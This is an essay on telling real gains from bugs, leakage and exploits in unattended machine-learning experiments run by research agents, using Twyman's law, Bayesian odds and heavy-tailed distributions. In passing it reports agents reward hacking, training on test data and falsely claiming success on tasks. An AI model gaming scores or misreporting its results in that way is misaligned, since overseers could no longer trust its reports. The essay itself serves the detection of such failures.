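# Treating implausibly large improvements as evidence of a bug in automated machine-learning experiments

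## How automated experiments are scored, and why large gains arouse suspicion

Much machine-learning research consists of small experiments in which a researcher changes the code that trains a model, trains the model again and compares the new score with the old one. AI systems called *research agents* now propose, code, run and interpret many of these experiments with little human help, and an agent can run about a hundred short ones in a night. Most of the changes it tries do nothing useful, but occasionally the score jumps by far more than anyone expected. The agent may have discovered something, or it may have made a mistake. For example, the model may have been trained on the test answers, or the scoring code may have a bug.

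The more surprising an improvement is, the harder professional experimenters look for a mistake before they believe it. This rule of thumb comes from radio and television audience research, and website experimenters later adopted it. How far it applies to experiments that no human watches depends partly on how those experiments are scored.

### One turn of the loop

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *autoresearch* (2026), a small and much-copied version of an automated experiment loop. Its three main files have different roles. The first prepares the training text and contains the code that evaluates the model, and the agent must not change it. The second contains the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of instructions that a human writes.

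In each turn, the agent picks an idea, such as halving the batch size (the number of examples the model processes before each weight update). It edits the training file and trains a small language model for five minutes. The evaluation code then measures how well the model predicts text it did not train on and returns a single score in bits per byte, where lower is better. If the score is the lowest so far, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise, it restores the previous version of the file. It then tries another idea.

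The score that a change has to beat is its *baseline*, and the measured improvement over the baseline is the *gain*. The code that runs the experiment, feeds it data and computes its score is the *harness*; in Karpathy's project the evaluation code that the agent may not edit is part of it. (Writers on coding agents also use "harness" for the program wrapped around the language model itself, which is a different thing.)

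Other groups have written stricter versions of the procedure. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) allows one idea per experiment, makes the agent save its edit before scoring it, and stops the loop when the budget runs out or after about 15 experiments without an improvement. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) calls the keep-or-revert rule "commit-or-discard", and each change the agent keeps becomes the new baseline. The rule is convenient but makes the search greedy, because the agent can only build on the last change it kept.

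*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agents could not score their own trials. In one of three tasks, the agents had to make an image classifier train faster without letting its accuracy fall below 96%. A separate script timed the training code, which could not report its own running time, and the evaluator disqualified any version that missed the accuracy target. Across all three tasks, the agents submitted 1,197 trials and the loop kept 45. After the launch, no human chose a proposal, repaired a failed trial or overrode a score.

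### What goes into a score

A model's score is informative only if it is measured on examples the model has not learned from, so experimenters split their data. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked them to improve it. The model learned from *training data*, 100,000 flights from 2005. The agents compared their successive versions on *validation data*, 100,000 flights from 2006 whose outcomes they could see. Another million flights from 2006, which no agent saw, served as *test data* for the final evaluation. Data that the experimenter keeps out of training and tuning is called *held-out data*. Karpathy's description of his loop mentions no test set, and every turn ends with a score on validation text.

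The *metric* is the quantity used as the score. For the flights, it was the chance that the model ranks a late flight above an on-time one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The starting program scored 0.7148.

*Leakage* happens when a model receives information about the answers, through the data or the pipeline, that would be unavailable in real use. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka themselves point out an example in the flight data. The departure-time field records when the plane actually left, which nobody forecasting a delay would know yet. Every agent worked with the same field, so comparisons between runs still hold, but the scores are weak evidence of how predictable delays are.

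The related problem for language models is *contamination*, where test items or their answers reach the model through its training data or through search. For example, a developer might collect training text from a web page that contains questions from a mathematics test.

An *exploit* is a way of raising the score without doing the intended task, such as adding a line to the training script that prints a better score than the trained model achieved. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model uses an exploit. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) applies the term to exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation process. *PostTrainBench* (2026) uses it more broadly, for any way of improving a benchmark score other than making the model more capable. Its definition includes training on test data and submitting a different model.

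### Four explanations of a jump

Suppose the score has just leapt. The gain may be real, or it may come from chance, an error or an exploit.

A *real gain* would persist on new data under correct scoring, and any other jump in the score is a *false gain*. In one of Ning and colleagues' tasks, an agent found that the training code used a slow routine for attention, the operation by which a language model relates the words of a text to one another. Replacing the routine freed time within the fixed budget, which later trials used to train on more text, and the score went up. A reader can follow each step from the edit to the higher score.

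The same code can give different scores by chance, because training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) calls this variation "seed noise" and credits an improvement only if it exceeds that noise. *Statistical Properties of the King Wen Sequence* (2026) trained one small model 30 times for five minutes each, changing only the seed, and the results ranged from 1.732 to 1.773 bits per byte, a spread of 0.041. Two apparent improvements from earlier in the same study, of 0.023 and 0.021, were well within that spread. Chance produced a larger difference in *MedForge-RSI* (2026), on a system for detecting faked medical images, where the best single result was a score of 87.0 but two further seeds gave 76.5 and 74.5. The average of the three was statistically indistinguishable from a control that did no learning.

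An error is an unintended fault in the data, the training code or the harness. An engineer writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly left Karpathy's loop running overnight, and a linter (a program that tidies source code) kept changing one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 whenever the agent saved its file. Nothing crashed, the scores were plausible, and the agent kept proposing ideas for about four hours on settings it had not chosen. The engineer found the fault only by reading the logs after the improvements had stopped. The error did not inflate the score, so checking only large gains would have missed it.

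Exploits are harder to identify because the word implies something about the agent's intent. An error and an exploit can give the same number. Suppose a classifier's accuracy rises from 80% to 99% because the test examples are in the training file. A careless script may have merged two files, or the agent may have found the test file and copied it in to raise the score. The result is worthless either way, but the repair differs. After an accident, fixing the script and rerunning the experiment is usually enough. An agent that copied the test file on purpose may look for another exploit once the overseer blocks this one, so the overseer also has to put the file out of reach and recheck the agent's earlier successes.

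Instructions can strongly affect whether agents use exploits, but they don't prevent a merging bug. *BAITBENCH* (2026) took a task in which agents train a language model further and deleted the rules that forbade specific cheats. Accuracy was much higher than in the original runs despite less training time, and the cheating included training on the test set. The experiment was small, with three runs per condition in the comparison it details. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a larger study by Chen and colleagues, covering 34 tasks, in which an explicit instruction not to use the public answers mostly removed the behaviour.

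Even so, intent often stays uncertain. In *PostTrainBench*, all the agents showed in their notes that they knew test data was off limits, yet GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept breaking this rule on one benchmark and frequently failed to recognise that it had. It is not obvious whether to call that an error or an exploit. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe what the delivered code did and make no claim about motive, which seems safer. To say more than that, an investigator needs the *trace*, the full record of the agent's actions, code and outputs.

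The flight experiment also suggests that a run can break the rules and still achieve a real gain. Five runs broke the rules by adding the labelled validation flights to their training data. They scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293 on the million hidden flights, while the best rule-abiding run scored 0.7695. No run had seen the hidden flights, but the added examples came from the same year, so the models may really have predicted the hidden flights better.

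### Twyman's law

The rule of thumb about surprising results is known as Twyman's law. Its standard wording, given by Kohavi (2023) in *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test*, is "Any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong". Tony Twyman was a British specialist in measuring radio and television audiences. According to Daily Research News Online's *Obituary* (2014), he worked on audience research methods from the 1950s and advised BARB, the British television audience research board, until 2010. He apparently never put the law in writing, but the textbook chapter *Twyman’s Law and Experimentation Trustworthiness* (2020) credits him with it and notes that several versions exist. The idea would come naturally to someone in that trade, because if a programme's audience seems to double in a week, a measurement fault is a more likely cause than a doubling of viewers.

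Ron Kohavi brought the law to website experiments. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows visitors either the existing page or a changed one and compares a metric such as clicks. Kohavi recalls invoking the law many times when colleagues at Microsoft and Airbnb presented extreme results, and says that "probably 9 out of 10 times" they found an issue that invalidated the result. In an interview with Statsig, an experimentation vendor, he repeats the figure and says that a team that sees a 10% improvement in its key metrics should stop and investigate.

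The fraction is one expert's recollection, and he qualifies it with "probably" and gives no tally of cases. It covers only results he had already found suspicious, and it doesn't separate bugs from chance. In the example he works through in 2023, a test showed a 75% increase in clicks after the wording on a button was changed. He suspects chance above all, because the test had about 22,000 visitors per version and he calculated that it needed 688,000.

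Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft write in *A Dirty Dozen* (2017) that perhaps the most common misreading of a metric is to credit a new feature with a change that a bug in the feature caused, though they don't give a rate. A metric can also mislead when there is no bug. When the MSN home page began opening links in a new tab, its average loading time appeared to worsen by 8.32%. Visitors no longer pressed the back button to return, so the quick reloads from the browser's memory dropped out of the average.

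Surprisingly large improvements are sometimes real, so an experimenter who dismissed every extreme result would discard some real gains. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, describes a change to how Bing displayed advertisements that took one engineer a few days and was worth more than $100 million a year. Bing runs over 10,000 experiments a year, and a simple feature brings an improvement of that size only once every few years.

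I would not apply the nine-in-ten figure to machine learning, and the 10% threshold doesn't apply well there either. Kohavi's experience comes largely from heavily tested websites, where he has almost never seen a key metric rise by more than 10%. In Ning and colleagues' language-model task, agents that had no control over the scoring raised the score by 38.7%.

### What changes when an agent runs the loop

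Automation allows more trials, which creates more chances for a false gain. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 693 runs of unchanged code, that a single-seed check on a benchmark for fast training would count about one in seven useless changes as an improvement. At that rate, an agent that tried a hundred useless changes overnight would report around fourteen improvements.

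Fewer people now read the code. Kahn's *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026) reports that Karpathy expects every leading AI laboratory to adopt such loops, with humans contributing "optionally". An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for a person reading the code. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes one agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although a check could verify none of them. The survey predicts that unsupervised loops will inherit the leakage and seed problems of human research and amplify them.

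Selection is probably the most serious difficulty. Only ten of the 312 runs in the main flight experiment broke the data rules, but those ten included the seven highest scores, so anyone who took the best result would have taken a run that broke the rules. A loop that keeps whatever scores highest selects this way on every turn. It also keeps results that score well by luck. A commenter in a Hacker News thread started by simonpure noticed that the last "kept improvement" on Karpathy's chart was a change of random seed.

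He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, trace much of the problem to a design common to most automated research systems, in which one score both guides the search and confirms the result. Because the agent works to raise that score, the score is weak evidence of success. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) adds that the agent optimising a metric is the last to notice when it has ranked the wrong candidate first.

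Keeping a false gain distorts later experiments. If a leak in the training code caused the gain, every later version inherits the leak. If luck caused it, the baseline score is now higher than the code would usually get, and the agent will discard real improvements that are too small to beat it.

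## When a larger gain makes an error more likely

Twyman's law comes from experience, but a short probability argument supports it. In *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014) apply the argument to sessions per user, the main metric of Microsoft's search engine Bing. They suppose that the effects seen in past experiments follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25%. A 2.0% improvement in a new experiment would then lie eight standard deviations from the centre. They put the probability of that at about one in a million billion, so they would suspect a mistake.

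The calculation shows that the result would be extremely unlikely if the experiment worked properly, but it is incomplete because it leaves out how likely the result would be if there were a bug. A bug is a better explanation only if it would make the result more likely.

### The argument step by step

Suppose a change to a model has raised its score by 4 percentage points. The case for suspecting an error has three premises:

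1. Real gains of 4 points are rare.
2. Experiments that contain an error show gains of about 4 points more often than sound experiments do.
3. Errors are not negligibly rare to begin with.

If all three hold strongly enough, an error is the probable explanation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes "strongly enough" exact:

*posterior odds of error = prior odds of error × likelihood ratio at the observed gain*

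Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. The *prior* odds are the odds of an error before anyone sees the score, and they depend on how often errors occur. The *posterior* odds are the odds of an error once the score is known. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a gain of this size is if the experiment contains an error than if it doesn't.

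An exploit counts as an error in this calculation because the formula does not include intent. Ordinary variation between random seeds counts as part of the spread of results from sound experiments.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 5% of experiments contain an error. In the other 95%, gains follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, so most changes do little and about one in 700 gains more than 3 points. Errors have larger and less predictable effects, so the gains they produce are also normal and centred on zero but have a standard deviation of 10 points. About a third of these gains exceed 4 points.

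With these assumptions, the likelihood ratio at a gain of *g* points is 0.1 × exp(0.495*g*²). The factor of 0.1 is there because gains from errors are spread over a range ten times as wide, which makes any particular small gain a tenth as likely. The exponential term grows because real gains quickly become rare as *g* increases.

For a gain of 4 points, the likelihood ratio is about 275. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by 275 gives odds of about 14.5 to 1, or a 94% chance of an error. For a gain of 3 points, the ratio is only 8.6 and the chance of an error is 31%. Going from 3 to 4 points therefore multiplies the odds of an error by 32, which is why a threshold for suspicion can seem so sharp.

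With a gain of 2 points, the chance of an error is 4%, slightly below the initial 5%, and with a gain of 1 point it is about 1%. In this example, a small gain is evidence that the experiment was sound. This follows from the assumption that errors usually have large effects.

### How well the premises hold

How rare large real gains are depends on which experiments one counts. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, estimate that perhaps one in 10,000 experiments at Bing improves a key metric by 10%, but they add that a start-up with an unoptimised site might do better. Similarly, an agent that starts from a carelessly written training script has more room for a large real gain than one that starts from a script improved over hundreds of trials, so a 4-point gain over the careless script should worry the agent's overseer less.

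Even without bugs, a positive result is less likely to be real when real effects are rare. In their 2014 paper, Kohavi and colleagues consider a test that detects 80% of real effects and wrongly reports an effect for 5% of useless changes. If a third of ideas work, a positive result is real 89% of the time. If one idea in 500 works, which is roughly how often they see a breakthrough at Bing, the figure falls to 3.1%. These false positives come from chance alone, and Kohavi and colleagues treat those caused by bugs and bad designs separately.

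It is harder to establish how often errors produce large gains, because anecdotes about individual bugs don't show how large a typical bug's effect is. Many bugs also lower the score. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Wikimedia Foundation, which funds Wikipedia, tested a donation box with rounded corners. The estimated effect was −15%, which the staff thought implausibly large. An outside statistician found that a bug had made the share of data in the group with the new box fluctuate between 50% and 100%, when it should have stayed at 50%.

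The argument therefore also applies to losses. An automated loop that reverts every change that lowers the score would have discarded that result without looking for a cause, and the bug would have remained for the next experiment.

Errors with small effects are a bigger problem for the worked example. Suppose half of all errors are subtle and produce gains with the same spread as sound experiments, as a few leaked test questions might. At a gain of 4 points, the chance of an error is still 88%, so the conclusion about large gains barely changes. At 1 point, the chance rises from about 1% to 3%, but a gain that small wouldn't look suspicious. An overseer who inspects only large gains will therefore miss most of the subtle errors.

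The remaining premise is that errors aren't negligibly rare, though they can be fairly rare and still make a large gain suspicious. If only 0.5% of experiments contained an error, an experiment with a 4-point gain would still have a 58% chance of containing one. At 0.1%, the chance would fall to 22%. Errors can be rare overall but common among the best results, as in the flight-delay experiment, where the few runs that broke the rules got the top scores.

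Kohavi recalls that about nine in ten of the extreme results he challenged were invalid, which is odds of 9 to 1. Starting from a 5% chance of an error, the formula gives those odds when the likelihood ratio is 171, which the worked example reaches at a gain of about 3.9 points. This doesn't confirm his figure, but it shows that errors don't have to be common, or gains absurdly large, for the figure to be right.

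Even when a large gain is probably false, the cause may be luck rather than an error. An academic study of 919 visits reported that rounded buttons raised clicks by 55%. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites with at least 1.9 million users each and estimated increases of between 0.16% and 0.73%. The original study had so few visits that chance could explain its result without a bug. For a sample that small, the curve for sound experiments has to be much wider than the curve for real effects, because it includes the noise.

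### When real gains have a heavy tail

The worked example depends on the *tails* of the two distributions, the parts far from the centre. A normal distribution has very thin tails. Values more than six standard deviations above the centre are over a million times rarer than values more than three above it. This makes a real gain of 6 points practically impossible in the example, but the assumption that real research gains have such thin tails may well be false.

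The Student *t* distribution has heavier tails than the normal distribution, and fewer "degrees of freedom" make them heavier. With three degrees of freedom and a scale of 1 point, it looks much like the normal curve near the centre. Far from the centre, doubling a threshold makes gains above it only about eight times rarer, so occasional breakthroughs are part of normal research under this distribution.

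The table gives the chance of an error at each observed gain, assuming a 5% chance before the gain is observed. In the last column, gains caused by errors also follow a Student *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, but with a scale of 10 points.

| Observed gain (points) | Real gains normal, errors normal | Real gains heavy-tailed, errors normal | Both heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
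| 2 | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| 3 | 31% | 8% | 7% |
| 4 | 94% | 17% | 16% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 80% | 78% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 93% | 95% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 1% | 98% |

When only the real gains have a heavy tail, a gain of 4 points no longer justifies much suspicion, because the chance of an error is 17%. That chance rises to 80% at 10 points and peaks at 93% near 20, then falls to about 1% at 50. A gain of 50 points is five standard deviations out even for an error, so errors almost never produce one. Real gains of that size are also extremely rare, but less rare than errors of that size.

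The 1% chance of an error at a gain of 50 points depends entirely on the assumption that errors have thin tails. Nothing in the way software fails suggests that they do, so it would be reckless to treat such a gain as safe. If errors also have a heavy tail, the chance stays near 98%, because the likelihood ratio levels off at 1,000 as gains get larger.

The conclusion therefore depends on whether errors or real improvements have the heavier tail at the observed size, not on the size alone. An overseer who calls a gain "too large to be real" is implicitly making a claim about how often errors produce gains that large.

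Smooth curves also leave out the limits of a real metric. A classifier that starts at 80% accuracy can gain at most 20 points. If the test answers leak completely, its accuracy may rise to 100%, so results produced by bugs can cluster at that score. A perfect score on a hard test is therefore suspicious even when the gain is modest.

### The statistics of surprising observations

Statisticians faced the same problem in deciding what to do with a measurement that conflicts with everything they previously believed. According to *Bayesian Robustness Modeling* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006), Bruno de Finetti first observed the effect of heavy tails in 1961, and Dennis Lindley described it in 1968. In 1973 Philip Dawid worked out the conditions under which a sufficiently extreme observation loses its influence. In 1979 Anthony O'Hagan distinguished distributions that allow this from those that never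 do, such as the normal.

The simplest case has one measurement, which equals the true effect plus some measurement error. The experimenter has a prior belief about the effect, centred on zero. Three combinations of tails give very different results:

- **Both normal.** The best estimate is a compromise. If the two distributions are equally wide, the estimate is always half the measured value, so a measured gain of 40 points gives an estimate of 20.
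- **Heavier tail on the measurement error.** The estimate rises with the measurement at first. Once the measurement is extreme enough, the estimate falls back towards zero, as if nobody had taken the measurement.
- **Heavier tail on the prior belief.** The estimate follows an extreme measurement closely, and the experimenter abandons the earlier belief.

O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review fifty years of this work in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* and criticise the compromise because it can conflict with both sources of information. For example, if the measurement of 40 points was sound, the estimate of 20 is far too low, and if a bug produced the 40, there is no reason to believe in 20 either. Heavy-tailed models usually favour one source and partly or wholly reject the other. O'Hagan and Pericchi also warn that the proofs don't cover models as complex as those statisticians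 routinely use.

Other statisticians calculate the chance of a fault directly, as the worked example does. Verdinelli and Wasserman (1991) model each observation as usually coming from a normal distribution, with a small probability of coming from one whose centre has shifted. They can then calculate the probability that a particular observation is an outlier. The worked example gives faulty results a wider distribution instead of a shifted one.

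### What Bing's experiments show about tails

In *A/B Testing* (2018, published in a journal in 2020 as *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*), Azevedo, Deng and colleagues tried to measure the tail of real effects using 1,466 experiments at Bing, which averaged about 19 million users each. Their main metric was the proportion of searches in which users found what they wanted. The standard deviation of the measured changes was 0.063%, but the largest change was 1.525%, about 24 standard deviations above the average. A normal distribution would essentially never produce such a value.

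After allowing for noise, they estimated a tail coefficient of 1.15, which corresponds to a Student *t* distribution with 1.15 degrees of freedom. With a tail that heavy, effects above a given large size are only a little more than twice as common as effects above double that size.

This changes how an experimenter should treat an outlier. A later paper, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019), compares estimates under different priors. A normal prior with the same mean and variance as the Bing data would cut every measured effect by about 60%. With a heavy-tailed prior, the experimenter should reduce small effects drastically, because they are probably due to luck, and leave extreme ones almost untouched.

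That need not contradict Twyman's law, because the two arguments compare a real effect with different alternatives. Alex Deng is an author of both. Azevedo and colleagues ask whether an outlier is real or lucky, and random noise has thin tails in an experiment with millions of users. Kohavi and colleagues ask whether it is real or a bug. Having more users makes a lucky outlier less likely, but it doesn't reduce the chance of a bug.

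Azevedo and colleagues could neglect bugs because they had tried to remove them by dropping every experiment that showed any sign of a technical problem, such as an unexpected difference in the number of users between groups. They warn that even if true effects were normally distributed, a few faulty experiments could make them look heavy-tailed. Researchers must therefore separate real gains from errors before they can learn how heavy the tail of real gains is. If they do this by discarding results that look too large, they will find a thin tail and conclude that they were right to discard those results.

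The Bing data still weaken the calculation about sessions per user. The tail coefficients varied between metrics, and two measures of long-run engagement had thinner tails, with coefficients near 4. Even with a coefficient of 4 and a scale of 0.25%, an improvement of 2.0% or more would happen about once in 1,500 experiments. That is rare enough to justify a search for bugs, but far more likely than one in a million billion. How strongly to suspect a bug would then depend on how often bugs produce such an improvement, which the original calculation did not need to include.

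Azevedo and colleagues warn against extrapolating their results to newer products or very different settings. Machine-learning experiments are a different setting, so the evidence from Bing shows that heavy tails are possible in them, but not how heavy the tails are.

### Evidence that is too good to be true

A hidden fault can also mean that more favourable evidence reduces confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a Roman pot dug up in Britain that is equally likely to have come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory tests the pot for a trace element found in British clay. The test detects the element in 70% of British pots but wrongly reports it in 30% of Italian ones, so the laboratory repeats the test.

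However, 1% of pots come from makers who added the element themselves, half of them in Britain and half in Italy. These pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. After five positive results in five tests, the probability that the pot is British peaks at about 95%. After twenty in twenty, it has fallen to about 62%, and further positives bring it closer to 50%. An ordinary British pot would almost certainly have failed at least one of the twenty tests, so twenty positives suggest that the maker added the element, in which case the results don't indicate where the pot was made.

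Gunn and colleagues apply the same model to police line-ups, where the fault is a biased line-up that steers every witness towards the suspect. If 1% of line-ups are biased, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree, and it starts to fall after the third. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. They connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if all 23 judges voted to condemn.

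A benchmark score has the same structure, because accuracy on a thousand questions is a count of a thousand small results that all came from one harness. If the answers have leaked, the model will get nearly every question right whether it is good or bad. In a discussion of generative AI and false positives in science, *Phantom Evidence* (2026) makes the general point that looking convincing is evidence only to the extent that it correlates with being true. A leak removes that correlation while making the score look more convincing.

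Repeating an experiment doesn't help if the same fault affects every repetition. Gunn and colleagues give an example from cryptography, where a computer tests whether a number is prime by running a randomised test many times. Each run catches a non-prime at least three times in four, so in theory, more runs can make the chance of a mistake as small as we want. But a memory fault can alter the program so that it accepts every number. They estimate that the chance of this happening in a month is about 2.6 in ten trillion, and no number of runs can bring the risk below that. Training a model with thirty different seeds has the same limitation. It can rule out a lucky seed, but if the test answers are in the training data, all thirty scores will be too high.

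Once the unusual maker becomes the likely explanation, the probability that the pot is British falls only to its original 50%. Similarly, finding a leak removes the evidence that a change to a model was useful, but it doesn't show that the change was useless. The agent or overseer should return to whatever they had good reason to believe before the experiment.

The probability doesn't have to return to 50% either. If 80% of the pots from unusual makers were British, it would settle at 80%. If the test still worked on those pots but less accurately, confidence would fall and then rise again as results accumulated. A partial leak might behave like this, because a better model could still score higher than a worse one even though both scores would be inflated.

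Gunn and colleagues recommend that decision rules include an upper threshold as well as a lower one when a hidden fault is possible and mistakes have serious consequences. A keep-or-revert loop normally has only the lower threshold, the baseline. With an upper threshold, the loop would hold an exceptionally large gain for inspection before building on it. The right upper threshold depends on the tails of the distributions involved. In the worked example, an error becomes more likely than not at about 3.3 points if real gains are normally distributed, but only at about 6.4 points if their distribution has a heavy tail.

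## How large real gains usually are

Before seeing the result, an overseer has to estimate how large real gains are likely to be. Physical limits are the firmest guide because no real gain can exceed them, and the limits of the task are a little less firm. If a gain is within both, the overseer can compare it with earlier gains on similar work, or calculate how much the change could achieve if it worked as the agent described.

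### Hardware limits

The KernelBench benchmark tests whether language models can write faster kernels, the small programs that do a GPU's arithmetic. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* calculates the shortest possible time for an Nvidia H100 GPU to multiply two 4096 × 4096 matrices in BF16, a 16-bit number format.

Each entry of the answer takes 4096 multiplications and about as many additions, and there are 4096² entries, so the total is 2 × 4096³ operations, or about 137 billion. The H100 can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. The chip must also read both matrices from memory and write the answer, about 96 megabytes in all, which takes 0.029 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second. It can do this during the arithmetic, so the arithmetic sets the minimum time.

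A sound experiment could not have given a time of 0.05 milliseconds. If an agent reports that time, there is almost certainly an error, even if the harness has been so reliable that an error seemed very unlikely beforehand.

The limit applies only to the standard method in BF16. Strassen's algorithm, from 1969, uses seven block multiplications instead of eight, which would lower the limit to about 0.12 milliseconds, and 8-bit arithmetic runs about twice as fast as 16-bit. A kernel that finishes in slightly under 0.138 milliseconds therefore did not do the specified calculation in the usual way. It may have used a clever method, but the lab has also seen kernels that computed nothing.

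The limit is also hard to reach, because it assumes that the chip never idles and reads each number from memory only once. Most well-optimised kernels are slower, so the lab recommends a closer look even at a runtime that only comes close to the limit.

### Limits of the task

On many machine-learning tasks, the highest achievable score is below perfect because some test labels are wrong and some outcomes depend on things that nobody could know in advance, such as a thunderstorm that delays a flight.

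Suppose a multiple-choice test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and a review finds that the answer key is wrong on 50 of them. A model that answered every question correctly would score 95.0%. If an agent reports 98.5%, its model must have matched the key on at least 35 of the 50 wrong answers. Random guessing would match only about 12 of them, so the model probably had access to the key.

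This is weaker than the hardware limit because a model can make the same mistakes as the answer key without having seen the key. If the key repeats a popular misconception, a model trained on web text may repeat it too. The overseer also needs to know roughly how many labels are wrong, and for many tests nobody has checked.

Text prediction also has a limit, but nobody knows where it is. The usual score is the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts each next piece of text. It cannot fall to zero because most sentences could continue in several ways. A Stanford course on language models relied on experience instead. Its *CS336 Spring 2025 Assignment 1 (Basics) Leaderboard* (2025) told students that a loss below 3.3 should not be easy to reach, and that anyone whose loss seemed "too good to be true" should check their data and vocabulary. Fourteen entries in the class beat 3.3,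 and the page marks the best three, with losses between 3.08 and 3.17, as verified. A loss below 3.3 was therefore a useful reason to check a result, but rejecting every such result would have excluded the best work in the class.

### Gains in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is an unusually complete public record of gains on a single task. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), contestants train a small language model on eight H100s and try to reach a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. They can change almost anything except the data. Because results vary between runs, they must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target.

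Karpathy's starting program took 45 minutes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records set by March 2026, which together reduced the time to 1.43 minutes. The table sorts individual records by how much they cut the previous time. The 2024 figures come from the project's own history and the later ones from a list in Brunborg's *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026). The table leaves out changes to how organisers measured the time.

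| Cut in training time | Records set in 2024 | First 29 records from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 0 | 12 |
| 1% to 3% | 0 | 13 |
| 3% to 10% | 7 | 4 |
| 10% to 20% | 4 | 0 |
| Over 20% | 5 | 0 |
| Median | 10% | 1.2% |

The largest of the 29 later cuts was 7.6%. In a second report, published in July, METR (2026) followed the record to April 2026 and found no single contribution above 8% since January 2025. A 10% cut was therefore ordinary in 2024, but by early 2026 it would have been the largest in more than a year.

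The early gains were large mainly because the starting program lacked techniques that other researchers already used. According to METR, contributors imported or adapted most of the ideas in the first 20 records and invented only one, an optimizer (the rule that updates a model's weights during training) called Muon. The author of record 12 cut the time by 30% by doing little more than switching to a newly released library function for attention.

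Small gains are easy to confuse with changes in measurement. In February 2025 the organisers changed the timing rules and banned a compiler setting, and the standing record became 2.2% slower. This slowdown is nearly twice the median improvement in the later period.

Records also tend to combine several changes, so they overstate what one edit usually achieves. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes and estimates that each saved between half a second and four seconds from a run that took more than two minutes.

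The probability calculation needs the distribution of gains across all experiments, but the list of records leaves out every idea that failed. Two prolific contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. They had spent an average of 24 hours on each of six records, which together gave a 9.8% improvement. METR roughly estimates that each 1% takes 16 hours of human work, but warns that this is very uncertain. One contributor needed only ten minutes for his last record. Still, by METR's estimate, a 10% gain that an agent reports from one small edit to the current record would typically have taken people about 160 hours to find.

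### Gains found by research agents

Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found about 20 lasting improvements, or roughly one per 35 experiments. Kahn reports that when Karpathy applied all the improvements to a larger model, it trained 11% faster.

nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy's notes on a related project, shows why this gain is credible. The agent had worked on a model with 12 layers, and Karpathy tested the changes on one with 24. The time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. If the 20 changes contributed equally, each saved about 0.6%.

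Karpathy trained the previous record-holding model seven times with identical code. Three of those models scored below GPT-2's 0.2565, although the average was just above it. With the agent's changes, five runs averaged 0.2690 in less training time.

Other overnight runs kept a larger share of their experiments. The engineer who wrote for O'Reilly kept nine of 40, for a total improvement of 5.9%, and Garry's List reports that another of Karpathy's runs kept 29 of 276. These rates are not comparable with the 20 in 700, because some of the kept changes may have helped only by chance, whereas the 20 also had to improve a larger model.

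The size of a gain also depends on how well optimised the starting point was. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19% gain after only 37 experiments on a model trained on his company's data, but that model may not have had months of earlier optimisation.

Gains usually shrink as a search goes on. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud computers, gave an agent 16 GPUs, and the agent submitted about 910 experiments with Karpathy's code. The first phase, of about 200 experiments, improved the score by 0.022 bits per byte. The next three phases improved it by 0.004, 0.002 and 0.001, and by the end each experiment gained less than 0.0001. A gain of 0.01 that would have been unremarkable in the first hour would have been very strange by the eighth.

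The agent also noticed that identical code scored about 0.005 better on the faster of its two types of GPU, which completed more training steps in five minutes. That difference is larger than the gain in any phase after the first. SkyPilot reports that the third phase's final score came from the faster GPU, so that phase's gain of 0.002 may come partly or entirely from the hardware.

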